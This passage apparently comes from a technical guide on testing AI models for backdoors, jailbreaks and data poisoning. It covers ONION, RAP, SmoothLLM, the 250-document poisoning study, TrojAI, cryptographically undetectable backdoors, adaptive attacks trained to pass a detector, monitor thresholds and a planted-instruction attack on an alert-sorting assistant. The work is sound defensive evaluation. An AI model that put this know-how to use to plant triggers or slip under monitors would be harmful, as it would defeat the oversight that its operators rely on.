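Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) adapted STRIP's entropy test to text in STRIP-ViTA, described in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*. Blending two sentences would make no sense, so they made 100 copies of each text and replaced 70% of the words in each copy with the most distinctive words from other texts. The table gives the miss rates at two false alarm rates.

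| Task | Miss rate at 3% false alarms | Miss rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, replacement words from any review | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Film reviews, replacement words from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |

The triggers were unusually easy to preserve because each poisoned film review contained seven trigger words among its 100 words. Replacing 70 words at random removes all seven from only about 7.5% of the copies, but would remove a single trigger word from 70%.

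ONION deletes one word at a time and measures whether the text becomes more fluent. Its measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict. For a text of n words, where p(w_i) is the probability that the language model gives to word i after the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−[log p(w_1) + … + log p(w_n)] / n)

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives each word a suspicion score, which is the perplexity of the full text minus the perplexity of the text without that word. It calculates the scores with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and removes high-scoring words before the suspect classifier receives the text. The method perturbs the input but does not measure the suspect model's sensitivity.

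Across experiments, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. In one set of film-review tests, the attack always worked when the trigger word remained and worked 18% of the time after ONION removed it. But unusual words can look like triggers. "Soccer" in an ordinary review scored 86.90, slightly higher than the 86.88 for "mb", a real trigger in another review.

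*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds a rare word to each text instead of removing one. The tester first adjusts the word's vector until adding the word to clean texts lowers the probability of one chosen class by at least a set amount, such as 0.1. In a triggered text, the trigger keeps the probability of the target class almost steady, so a small fall is suspicious. The adjustment requires access to the word vectors, and the tester has to guess the target class or repeat the process for each class. After the adjustment, testing each text takes only two runs of the model.

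Yang and colleagues compared the three approaches on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with a single trigger in each text. The false alarm rates were between 0.7% and 1.6%.

| Texts and trigger | STRIP misses | ONION misses | RAP misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Film reviews, whole sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Twitter posts, rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0% |
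| Online comments, rare word | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Online comments, rare word with only its vector poisoned | 68.8% | 27.2% | 9.7% |

ONION failed against whole-sentence triggers because a natural sentence hardly affects fluency. It did badly on offensive posts because it also deleted the swear words, which led the classifier to label those posts inoffensive. RAP's results are impressive, but its developers ran the competing methods themselves, and every trigger was a fixed word or sentence. They suggest that an attacker could remove the difference RAP measures by training the model to be equally stable on clean texts, but they did not test that attack.

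*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes newer attacks, including triggers based on writing style or sentence structure and backdoors that make a model write exploitable code or comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION would be less effective against structural triggers, which insert no odd word. STRIP-ViTA and RAP rely on class probabilities, so neither applies directly to a model that writes whole paragraphs.

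### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

SmoothLLM is a defence against evasion attacks. One such attack, GCG, searches for a string of odd-looking characters that causes a jailbreak when added to a harmful request. These strings are fragile. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of a string's characters, some kinds of edit reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence, a text version of randomized smoothing, works as follows:

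1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each answer is objectionable.
3. Take a majority vote of those judgements.
4. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority.

Without the defence, the GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. When the defence used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%. Against PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to write fluent prompts, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

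The voting rule explains much of this difference. If α is the chance that the attack fails on one edited copy, and the copies are independent, the chance of blocking it is the probability that at least half of the N copies fail:

P(blocked) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a 99% chance of blocking the attack, but an α of 30% gives only 15%, which is worse than using a single edited copy. A nonsense string usually stops working after a few random edits, but a fluent request still makes sense with a few typing errors, so more copies may not help against it.

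Increasing q would disrupt more attacks but also more ordinary prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Vicuna's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character edits as effective against nonsense strings but only moderately effective against PAIR. It warns that they can also make ordinary requests incomprehensible, and recommends transformations that preserve meaning instead.

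Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee, but it assumes that an attack always fails once k characters of its string have changed. In their experiments, a few edited strings still worked, so the assumption held only approximately. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM instead.

SmoothLLM also tested an adaptive attack, which optimised strings against an approximation of the defended model, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. This is some evidence that the defence works against attackers who continue to use nonsense strings, but an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM could write a fluent prompt instead.

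### How many poisoned documents are enough

An attacker may also be able to plant a trigger in the public web pages that developers use to train language models. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean a huge number of documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

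They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. The larger models received proportionally more clean text. They also varied the amount of data and used three random seeds for each configuration, training 72 models in total.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

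Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

When they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset), the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

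This makes screening the training data much harder. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were about as long, the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens would contain about 155 million documents. A screening test with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would flag about 15,500 clean documents, or 62 for every poisoned one.

The result does not show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to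 German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set.

### Searching for triggers in 2026

A tester can't try every possible phrase, so recent work tries to narrow the search. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the scanner tries to extract memorised poisoning examples from the model, finds strings that recur in them and ranks these strings as possible triggers. The ranking uses changes in the model's output probabilities and patterns in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes, and doesn't have to retrain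 the model.

The scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers, so it may miss those that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates that weakness with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a particular phrase. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The experiment tested the scanner's starting assumption but did not run the whole scanner, and each text was only 30 tokens long, so longer samples might have revealed more. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal activity, ranked the relevant text second among the same samples. The first and third were meaningless strings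 of numbers.

How closely a tester has to guess the trigger probably depends on how the attacker trained the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that other trigger words also produced harmful answers. A tester might find such a backdoor with an approximate guess. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned usually behaved normally when given a similar-looking string. An attacker who trains a model to ignore similar strings could make the search much harder.

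Most of the recent methods require the model's internals:

| Work | How it uses changed inputs | How it uses model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Measures how candidate triggers change the output | Ranks candidates partly by attention patterns |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | Scores sampled texts instead of perturbing a prompt | Scores the texts by internal activity |
| *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* | Moves and replaces known triggers to study them | Disables neurons linked to the backdoor |
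| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Not its main method | Removes unknown backdoors through mechanisms they share with a dummy one |
| *LLM Forensics* | Compares triggered prompts with controls | Separates internal activity into features |

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into features, few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so turning one off could leave the backdoor working. The method also starts with prompts known to contain the trigger, so it is better suited to investigating a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

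Even when nobody knows the trigger, a model's internal signals can also show that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's internal activity to detect, with an AUC above 0.99, when it was about to misbehave. The paper warns that a different family of models, or a backdoor trained to evade the detector, may not produce the same signal.

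An agency that can only send prompts to the patrol-report model can't use these internal methods. It can still insert suspicious phrases into prompts and compare the answers, but it needs a way to rule out innocent explanations for any change.

### Separating a trigger from ordinary sensitivity

A language model's answer can change after an edit to its input because the edit contains a trigger, because the model is sensitive to harmless changes in wording, or because the model happened to choose different tokens. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

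Suppose the patrol-report model recommends "not urgent" in 10% of runs on one unchanged report. Two runs on that report would give different recommendations 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A tester who ran the report once before an edit and once after it would expect an 18% flip rate even if the edit had no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but the tester then sees only the most likely answer. A trigger that raised the chance of "not urgent" from 1% to 40% would leave that answer unchanged. Repeated sampling at the temperature used in service would reveal the increase.

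Suppose the tester runs the original report 100 times and gets ten "not urgent" answers, then adds a suspicious phrase and gets 25 in another 100 runs. The increase is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±10, so random variation alone probably doesn't explain it. But the phrase may still be harmless. Vicuna had no planted trigger, yet it lost 5.5 points of accuracy when Robey and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the characters in its prompts.

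To measure ordinary sensitivity, the tester adds harmless phrases of similar length in the same position and runs each version 100 times. If 19 harmless phrases each produce between 4 and 31 "not urgent" answers, a suspicious phrase that produces 25 is unremarkable, but one that produces 95 deserves investigation. The controls should include some equally odd phrases, since a model may react to any strange string. They should also include some close variants of the suspicious phrase, which help show how specific the effect is.

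For free-text answers, a judge can decide whether pairs of answers mean the same thing. The tester then calculates:

excess disagreement = disagreement between original and edited prompts − average disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt

For yes-or-no answers, this excess disagreement equals the square of the difference between the two rates. With rates of 10% and 25%, answers to the two prompts disagree 30% of the time, while repeated runs of the same prompt disagree about 28% of the time on average, an excess of about 2 percentage points. If the suspicious phrase raised the rate from 10% to 95%, the excess would be about 72 points.

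Testing many phrases produces false alarms even with good controls. As with reference networks, 19 controls leave a 5% false alarm rate, so about 50 of 1,000 harmless phrases would have a larger effect than all their controls. The tester should retest those 50 on different reports with new controls. The full procedure takes 2,100 runs per phrase and report, including the original and the controls, so it makes sense to start with perhaps ten runs of each version and save the full test for phrases with large effects.

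## Checking that the tests would catch an attack

The detection rates in the last few sections were measured on other people's networks, so they may not hold for the drone classifier. Before the agency uses a test to accept or reject a model, it should try the test on networks that it knows do or don't have backdoors. It can only be sure which ones do if it plants the backdoors itself.

### A trial with planted backdoors

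The trial needs two teams. A planting team prepares the networks, and a testing team has to say which ones have backdoors.

1. The planting team trains clean and backdoored networks on drone images, using the supplier's architecture if it knows it.
2. It checks that each backdoor works and records how often.
3. The testing team chooses its thresholds on a separate group of networks and writes them down.
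4. It receives the trial networks as numbered files, without knowing which triggers the planting team used or how many networks have one.
5. It runs the test once and gives a verdict on every file. Only then does the planting team reveal the answers.

The two sets of networks should match in everything except the backdoor, including training length and clean accuracy. If the backdoored networks had all trained for longer, a test that responded only to training length would appear to detect backdoors very well. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many detectors still worked well when the architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes and the model's accuracy.

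A backdoor is much easier to find in a public model that a supplier has fine-tuned than in a network trained from scratch, because a tester can compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. If the agency means to use a test on networks trained from scratch, a trial on fine-tuned ones would therefore overstate how well the test works.

Some of the clean networks should be difficult cases. For example, the planting team could train a few on correctly labelled pictures of vehicles with orange panels. If a test flags those networks, the panel has caused a false positive.

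Testers have to set the thresholds before seeing the answers, because almost any test can be made to look good by adjusting it afterwards. Erichson and colleagues adjusted their noise levels this way.

### What 27 out of 30 can show

Suppose the trial produces these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored networks | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Clean networks | 2 | 58 | 60 |

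The miss rate is 10% and the false alarm rate is 3.3%. The agency should report them separately, because a combined figure depends on the mix of networks. The test classifies 85 of 90 networks correctly, or 94%. A useless test that passed every network would also score 94% if only five of the 90 had backdoors.

With so few networks, both rates are uncertain. The exact 95% interval runs from 73% to 98% for the detection rate and from 0.4% to 11.5% for the false alarm rate. If the true detection rate were 73%, the test would catch 27 or more of 30 networks only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98%, the test would catch 27 or fewer about as rarely.

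Even catching all 30 planted backdoors would not show that the test rarely misses one. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. This chance is 5% when m = 9.5%, so a test that misses nearly one backdoor in ten would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the agency would have to plant about 300 backdoors and catch them all.

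These calculations assume that the 30 results are independent. If the planting team used three triggers and trained ten networks with each, the test may catch all ten networks that share a trigger or miss all ten, and the trial would then provide little more information than three results. It would be better to use a different trigger for each network.

The intervals also apply only to backdoors like the planted ones. Calculating them assumes that the 30 are a random sample of the backdoors the planting team might have made, but a real attacker doesn't draw from that collection and has good reason to avoid it. Planting another 300 patch triggers would narrow the interval for patches but provide no information about a trigger that tints the whole image.

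This can greatly change how much a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor. Suppose one supplied network in 100 has a backdoor, and the test catches 90% of familiar types but no unfamiliar ones (invented figures again). A pass then lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1% if every attacker uses a familiar type, but only to about 0.6% if half of them use an unfamiliar one.

The agency can at least break the results down by type of trigger. For example, the 27 catches might be all ten small patches, all ten faint patterns and seven of ten colour filters. The interval for filters alone would then be 35% to 93%. The agency can also hold back one type of trigger while the testing team develops its test, then measure how many triggers of that type the test catches.

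### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, organised blind trials of this kind between 2020 and 2024. The programme's evaluators, led by NIST, produced 19,264 networks in 27 sets, and about half had backdoors. The first sets contained image classifiers with coloured polygons or photo filters as triggers. Later sets included text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

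In most rounds, NIST published a training set with the answers and kept a test set and a holdout set on its own computers. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network access. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, so it might have tuned its detector to the test set, and NIST used the holdout set to check for this. When the evaluators examined several teams' submissions, the detectors often did better on the published networks than on the hidden ones, but no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not gained from tuning to the test set.

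The evaluators also tried to make it hard to pass the trials for the wrong reason. They added triggers to examples from classes the triggers were not supposed to affect and kept the correct labels, so that the networks learned the intended rule. They made the networks as accurate and resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, because ordinary errors and weaknesses can look like backdoors. False alarms were still a problem throughout the programme.

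Most of the detectors either looked for statistical oddities in the weights or tried to reconstruct the trigger. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with many reference networks. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. The table gives AUCs for three teams' trigger-reconstruction methods.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
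|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text models, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Network-traffic models, February 2024 | not listed | 0.71 | not listed |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not listed |

The three teams' results differ widely even though all three used the same general idea. A buyer who knows only that a product "reconstructs triggers" therefore knows very little about how well it works. Reese and colleagues report such results for 17 rounds, which they present as the approach's successes, so the table probably overstates how well it would do on a new kind of model.

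The choice of score also affected what the teams worked on. The programme first ranked them by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams responded by adjusting their probabilities and avoiding extreme values, so the evaluators made AUC the main measure. AUC is fairer to a detector that ranks networks well, but a team with an AUC of 1.00 might still have picked the wrong threshold in advance.

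### How well the scores carried over

The perfect scores for language models came from a round with only 12 models in its test set. If half of them had backdoors, catching all six would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%.

The triggers were also unusually easy to find. For example, a model trained on the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given the word "mercury", which revealed the trigger. The evaluators later switched to behaviours that a detector couldn't find this way, such as answering a question correctly and then advertising an invented product.

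Each backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the four leading teams' best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in the official test, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors did much better in the same experiment on question-answering models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. It is hard to predict which result the drone classifier would resemble, so the agency should include some unreliable backdoors in its own trial.

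Detectors that worked in one round often did poorly in another, even when the task was the same. One team's detectors did well on the image classifiers from December 2020 but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with experience, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August networks and fairly well on the December ones. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit on the holdout data varied.

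A single average would hide failures that matter to a buyer facing a particular attacker, as in the 2026 comparison of training-data screens by Yang and colleagues.

Reese and colleagues conclude that finding backdoors is feasible but not simple, and that nobody can yet be sure of removing one completely. They describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models, despite the scores of 1.00. This apparent conflict is probably due to the triggers, which were fixed phrases in the 2024 round but can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation in newer attacks.

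### Simulating a failure to test the monitor

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a National Academies report on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls testing every possible backdoor trigger intractable. It recommends making backdoors hard to plant and, where an attack would degrade overall performance, monitoring the system while it runs. Testers then need to simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitor detects it.

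The agency could test the monitor by running recorded flights through the drone system, replacing the label "truck" with "bus" on some of the images, and seeing whether an alarm goes off. The agency doesn't need to guess the trigger for this test, because the monitor checks for the effects of a backdoor. The agency should also run untouched flights to count false alarms, and try a network with a planted backdoor, since a real backdoor may change the probabilities as well as the label.

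In an invented example, a classifier labels 2,000 vehicles a day and normally calls 200 of them buses. If the labels are independent, chance gives that count a standard deviation of about 13. The monitor raises an alarm above 240, which is three standard deviations above normal. The testers find that relabelling 100 trucks as buses sets off the alarm every time, and relabelling five almost never does. Relabelling about 60 sets it off on 95% of days.

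The monitor would therefore detect an opponent who hid a whole convoy but not one who hid five important trucks. This is consistent with the National Academies' advice, which recommends monitors only for attacks that degrade overall performance. The simulation may be most useful for showing the agency how large an attack has to be before anyone notices it.

The agency can test other monitors in the same way. If an operator checks 100 randomly chosen images a day against the classifier's labels, the chance of seeing at least one of the five trucks is about 23%. Checking every image before somebody acts on it would be more useful than checking more images at random.

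### Attackers who know the test

So far the planting team has not known which test it faces. A supplier who wants to sell a backdoored network might find out, so the agency should also run a trial in which it gives the planting team the test's code and thresholds and asks for a backdoor that passes.

One way to build such a backdoor is to include the test in the training. If S is the suspicion score that the test would give the network, the planting team trains it to minimise:

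loss = loss on clean images + loss on triggered images + λS

Raising λ puts more weight on passing the test. For several values of λ, the team records the test's score, the network's clean accuracy and how often the trigger works. If the trigger stops working by the time the network passes, the attacker has had to give up the trigger to pass the test. If the network passes while the trigger still works and clean accuracy stays high, the test offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

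As with masked gradients, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not try hard enough. The planting team should report how long it spent and what it tried. It should also have an incentive to succeed, which a detector's developers usually lack. Even SCALE-UP's developers evaded it, and an outside team might have done so more effectively.

The TrojAI scores mostly don't answer this question. Reese and colleagues write that adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb, but the programme explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, and they list adaptive triggers as future work. Those AUCs are best read as results against attackers who had not studied the detector.

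### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would defeat any practical test. It gives two ways to build them, under different assumptions about the tester and the attacker.

The first method works on any model and hides the backdoor from a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest supplier adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. To see any difference, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe would take more computing than is feasible. Testing with noisy, blurred or rotated images would not help,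 however many were used. A tester who has the weights might notice the extra component, however.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features, which are produced by transforming each input using randomly chosen numbers. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

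Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions. This is right in the sense that no practical test can detect every backdoor, but the tests in the earlier sections do find many ordinary ones. The second construction covers only specific algorithms, so it doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in a typical image network. The drone's camera may offer some further protection, because an attacker would have to get an exact signature through haze, distance and compression.

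*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom. In such an attack, the network learns to recognise triggers purely from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a rule for recognising triggers that is about as accurate. If that rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the network, and the backdoor doesn't work.

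Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule improved together when the secret key was simple, and both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its result is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs. The agency would have none before it accepts the drone classifier, though it might collect some after an incident.

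The agency has other defences if detection fails. It can train the network itself, with its own random numbers, which rules out the second construction. It can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, by retraining the network or by altering its inputs, for example by blurring them. Reese and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that this could be a practical alternative to detection.

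TrojAI's later rounds tested methods for reducing an attack's success. They scored each method on fidelity, the share of the attack's success that it removes multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy that it preserves. For image classifiers, one method scored at least 0.94. For language models, the best entry on the leaderboard in December 2024 scored 0.52, while the example code that NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. The first part of the score is automatically 1 for clean models, so even 0.52 may reflect very little protection.

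### What the agency may report after a pass

A pass does not justify the statement "this model has no backdoor". The agency can report that a named test, at a threshold chosen in advance, found no backdoor in a particular file. It should add the results of the planted trial, with intervals for misses and false alarms, and list the types of trigger in the trial along with how reliably they worked. It should also say whether anybody tried to evade the test. For the drone classifier, the report might read as follows (all figures invented):

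> The test did not flag this network. In a blind trial, it detected 27 of 30 planted backdoors (95% interval 73% to 98%) and flagged 2 of 60 clean networks. The triggers were patches, faint patterns and colour filters that worked at least 60% of the time. We did not test triggers that depend on the vehicle's class, and nobody tried to evade the test.

Since the test can't cover every attack, the report also needs evidence about where the network came from. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, recommend that assessors trace the data's chain of custody, review the source code and, if possible, train the model independently. They also note that an intruder can replace a stored model, alter part of its file or change a threshold in a settings file. Even a perfect test of the original network would not detect these changes.

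| Question that the test leaves open | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| Do the drones run the network that the agency tested? | A cryptographic hash of the model and settings files, checked at every installation |
| Who could have altered the training images? | Records of each image's source, every transfer and everyone with access |
| How did the supplier make the network? | Training code, settings, random seeds and the name of any public model it started from |
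| Do that data and code produce a network like this one? | Results from a network that the agency trained independently |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the network since the test, but not that the network was clean to begin with. Independent training removes a backdoor that the supplier wrote directly into the weights, but it reproduces one that comes from poisoned images. The agency therefore needs records of where the images came from even if it trains the network itself.

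If the supplier refuses to provide some of this evidence, the report should list the missing items. The result no longer applies once the supplier updates the network, because even a small amount of further training on new images could add a backdoor.

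## From sensitivity to mission outcomes

From a test report, the agency can learn how often the drone classifier mislabels noisy images and whether a search found a backdoor. A commander wants to know whether the drones will find the right vehicles in time for somebody to act. The mission outcome is whether the whole system, including its operators, achieves what the commander sent it to do.

A classifier's accuracy can drop a lot with little effect on the mission if other parts of the system correct its errors. The mission can also fail when accuracy barely changes, if an opponent chooses which images the classifier gets wrong.

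### What US defence testers have to check

In February 2025 the Department of Defense issued a guidebook on developmental testing of systems that contain AI, meaning tests done while engineers are still building them. Its checklist covers whether testers have checked the data for poisoning and adequately measured each model's robustness and brittleness, the tendency of outputs to change sharply after a very small change in input.

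The checklist's specific questions about random noise and transformed data apply only to clustering models, which sort unlabelled data into groups of similar items. The tester adds a little noise, or converts categories into numbers, and checks whether the number of groups or their membership changes much. A noise test of the drone classifier would come under the general question about brittleness, and the checklist sets no noise level or pass mark for that question.

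The guidebook also distinguishes a robust model from a robust system. Perturbation tests usually examine the model alone, but a system is robust only if it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission. System robustness is harder to assess because the model interacts with other components and with people.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers two later kinds of testing, operational testing of how well a system works in realistic use and live fire testing of its survivability and lethality. Live fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion, and attempts to question the model or extract information from it. Test plans must also account for malicious or accidental poisoning. Testers need an independent set of test data that the developers never receive, including some examples unlike those in training.

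As issued in December 2024, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore apply to a US military version of the drone classifier but not to the patrol-report model.

The guidance is still developing. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, their slides for a June 2025 webinar, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited testers to take part in a second version of the guidebook. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers military systems that act physically on their own, but not decision aids that don't. The February guidebook is more relevant if the drone classifier only advises an operator, but testers would need both if the drone used the labels to decide where to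 fly.

### Tracing an error to a mission failure

To connect a sensitivity test to a mission, the tester can:

1. define mission failure in measurable terms, such as reporting fewer than 90% of the trucks on a route within two minutes;
2. follow the classifier's output through tracking, other sensors, the operator and the final decision;
3. work out which errors each stage corrects, passes on or makes worse;
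4. choose perturbations that could occur in service, including some that an opponent would choose;
5. vary them in simulation, recording both the classifier's errors and the mission outcome;
6. repeat some of the simulated missions in live trials and compare the results.

Whether an attack has succeeded also depends on how failure is defined. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if the attacker could feasibly carry it out and the resulting AI behaviour defeats one of the system's operational objectives. Its example is an assistant that sorts computer-security alerts. Without breaking into a computer, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it and the system fails at its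 job.

The proposal is conceptual and has no measurements, but it would suit the patrol-report model. A planted phrase that changes a recommendation to "not urgent" would count as a successful attack if an analyst then read an important report too late. The same phrase might do no harm if analysts read every report within the hour.

The agency may not be able to test the model separately. The Department of Defense guidebook describes systems in which the government can't send inputs directly to the model. Testers must then design whole-system tests that would expose the usual failures of machine learning, such as sharp changes after small differences in input. The guidebook also warns that standard contract wording on "software" may not cover the model, and wording on "data" may not cover the training data.

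### How a good detector can make an unusable system

The guidebook gives a hypothetical example of a system that samples the air and uses machine learning to detect chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, training will heavily penalise missed attacks. The model will then tend to raise more false alarms, perhaps so many that troops can't use it.

False alarms do harm when they lead troops to put on protective gear they don't need. The National Academies' *Risk Assessment in the Testing, Evaluation, and Use of Standoff Detectors* describes the commander's choice. Protective gear reduces a unit's fighting efficiency whether or not an attack comes. Going without it does no harm unless there is an attack, in which case the harm is great.

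Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector takes 144 samples a day and the enemy attacks once in 100 days. Each false alarm causes one hour in protective gear, which counts as one unit of harm. A missed attack counts as 1,000 units. The table compares two settings of the same detector over those 100 days.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the attack | 99.9% | 95% |
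| False alarm rate per sample | 2% | 0.02% |
| False alarms | 288 | 3 |
| Harm from false alarms | 288 | 3 |
| Expected harm from a missed attack | 1 | 50 |
| Total harm | 289 | 53 |

The sensitive setting detects a larger share of attacks but does more than five times as much harm. It would be the better choice only if a missed attack were at least 5,800 times as bad as an hour in protective gear. Only commanders can make that judgement, so developers shouldn't settle it by choosing a training formula.

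The comparison also assumes that troops obey every alarm. With nearly three false alarms a day, they might start to ignore some. If they ignored one in ten alarms, the sensitive setting would protect them in only 90% of attacks, fewer than the strict setting would.

The guidebook therefore advises testers to find out what developers are trying to maximise and what the contract pays for. It also suggests training several trial models with different penalties for each kind of error, to show which combinations of error rates are possible. Sensitivity tests need the same care, because a flip rate counts a change from "no agent" to "agent" the same as the reverse, although the first makes troops put on protective gear and the second leaves them unprotected.

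### Three frames out of five

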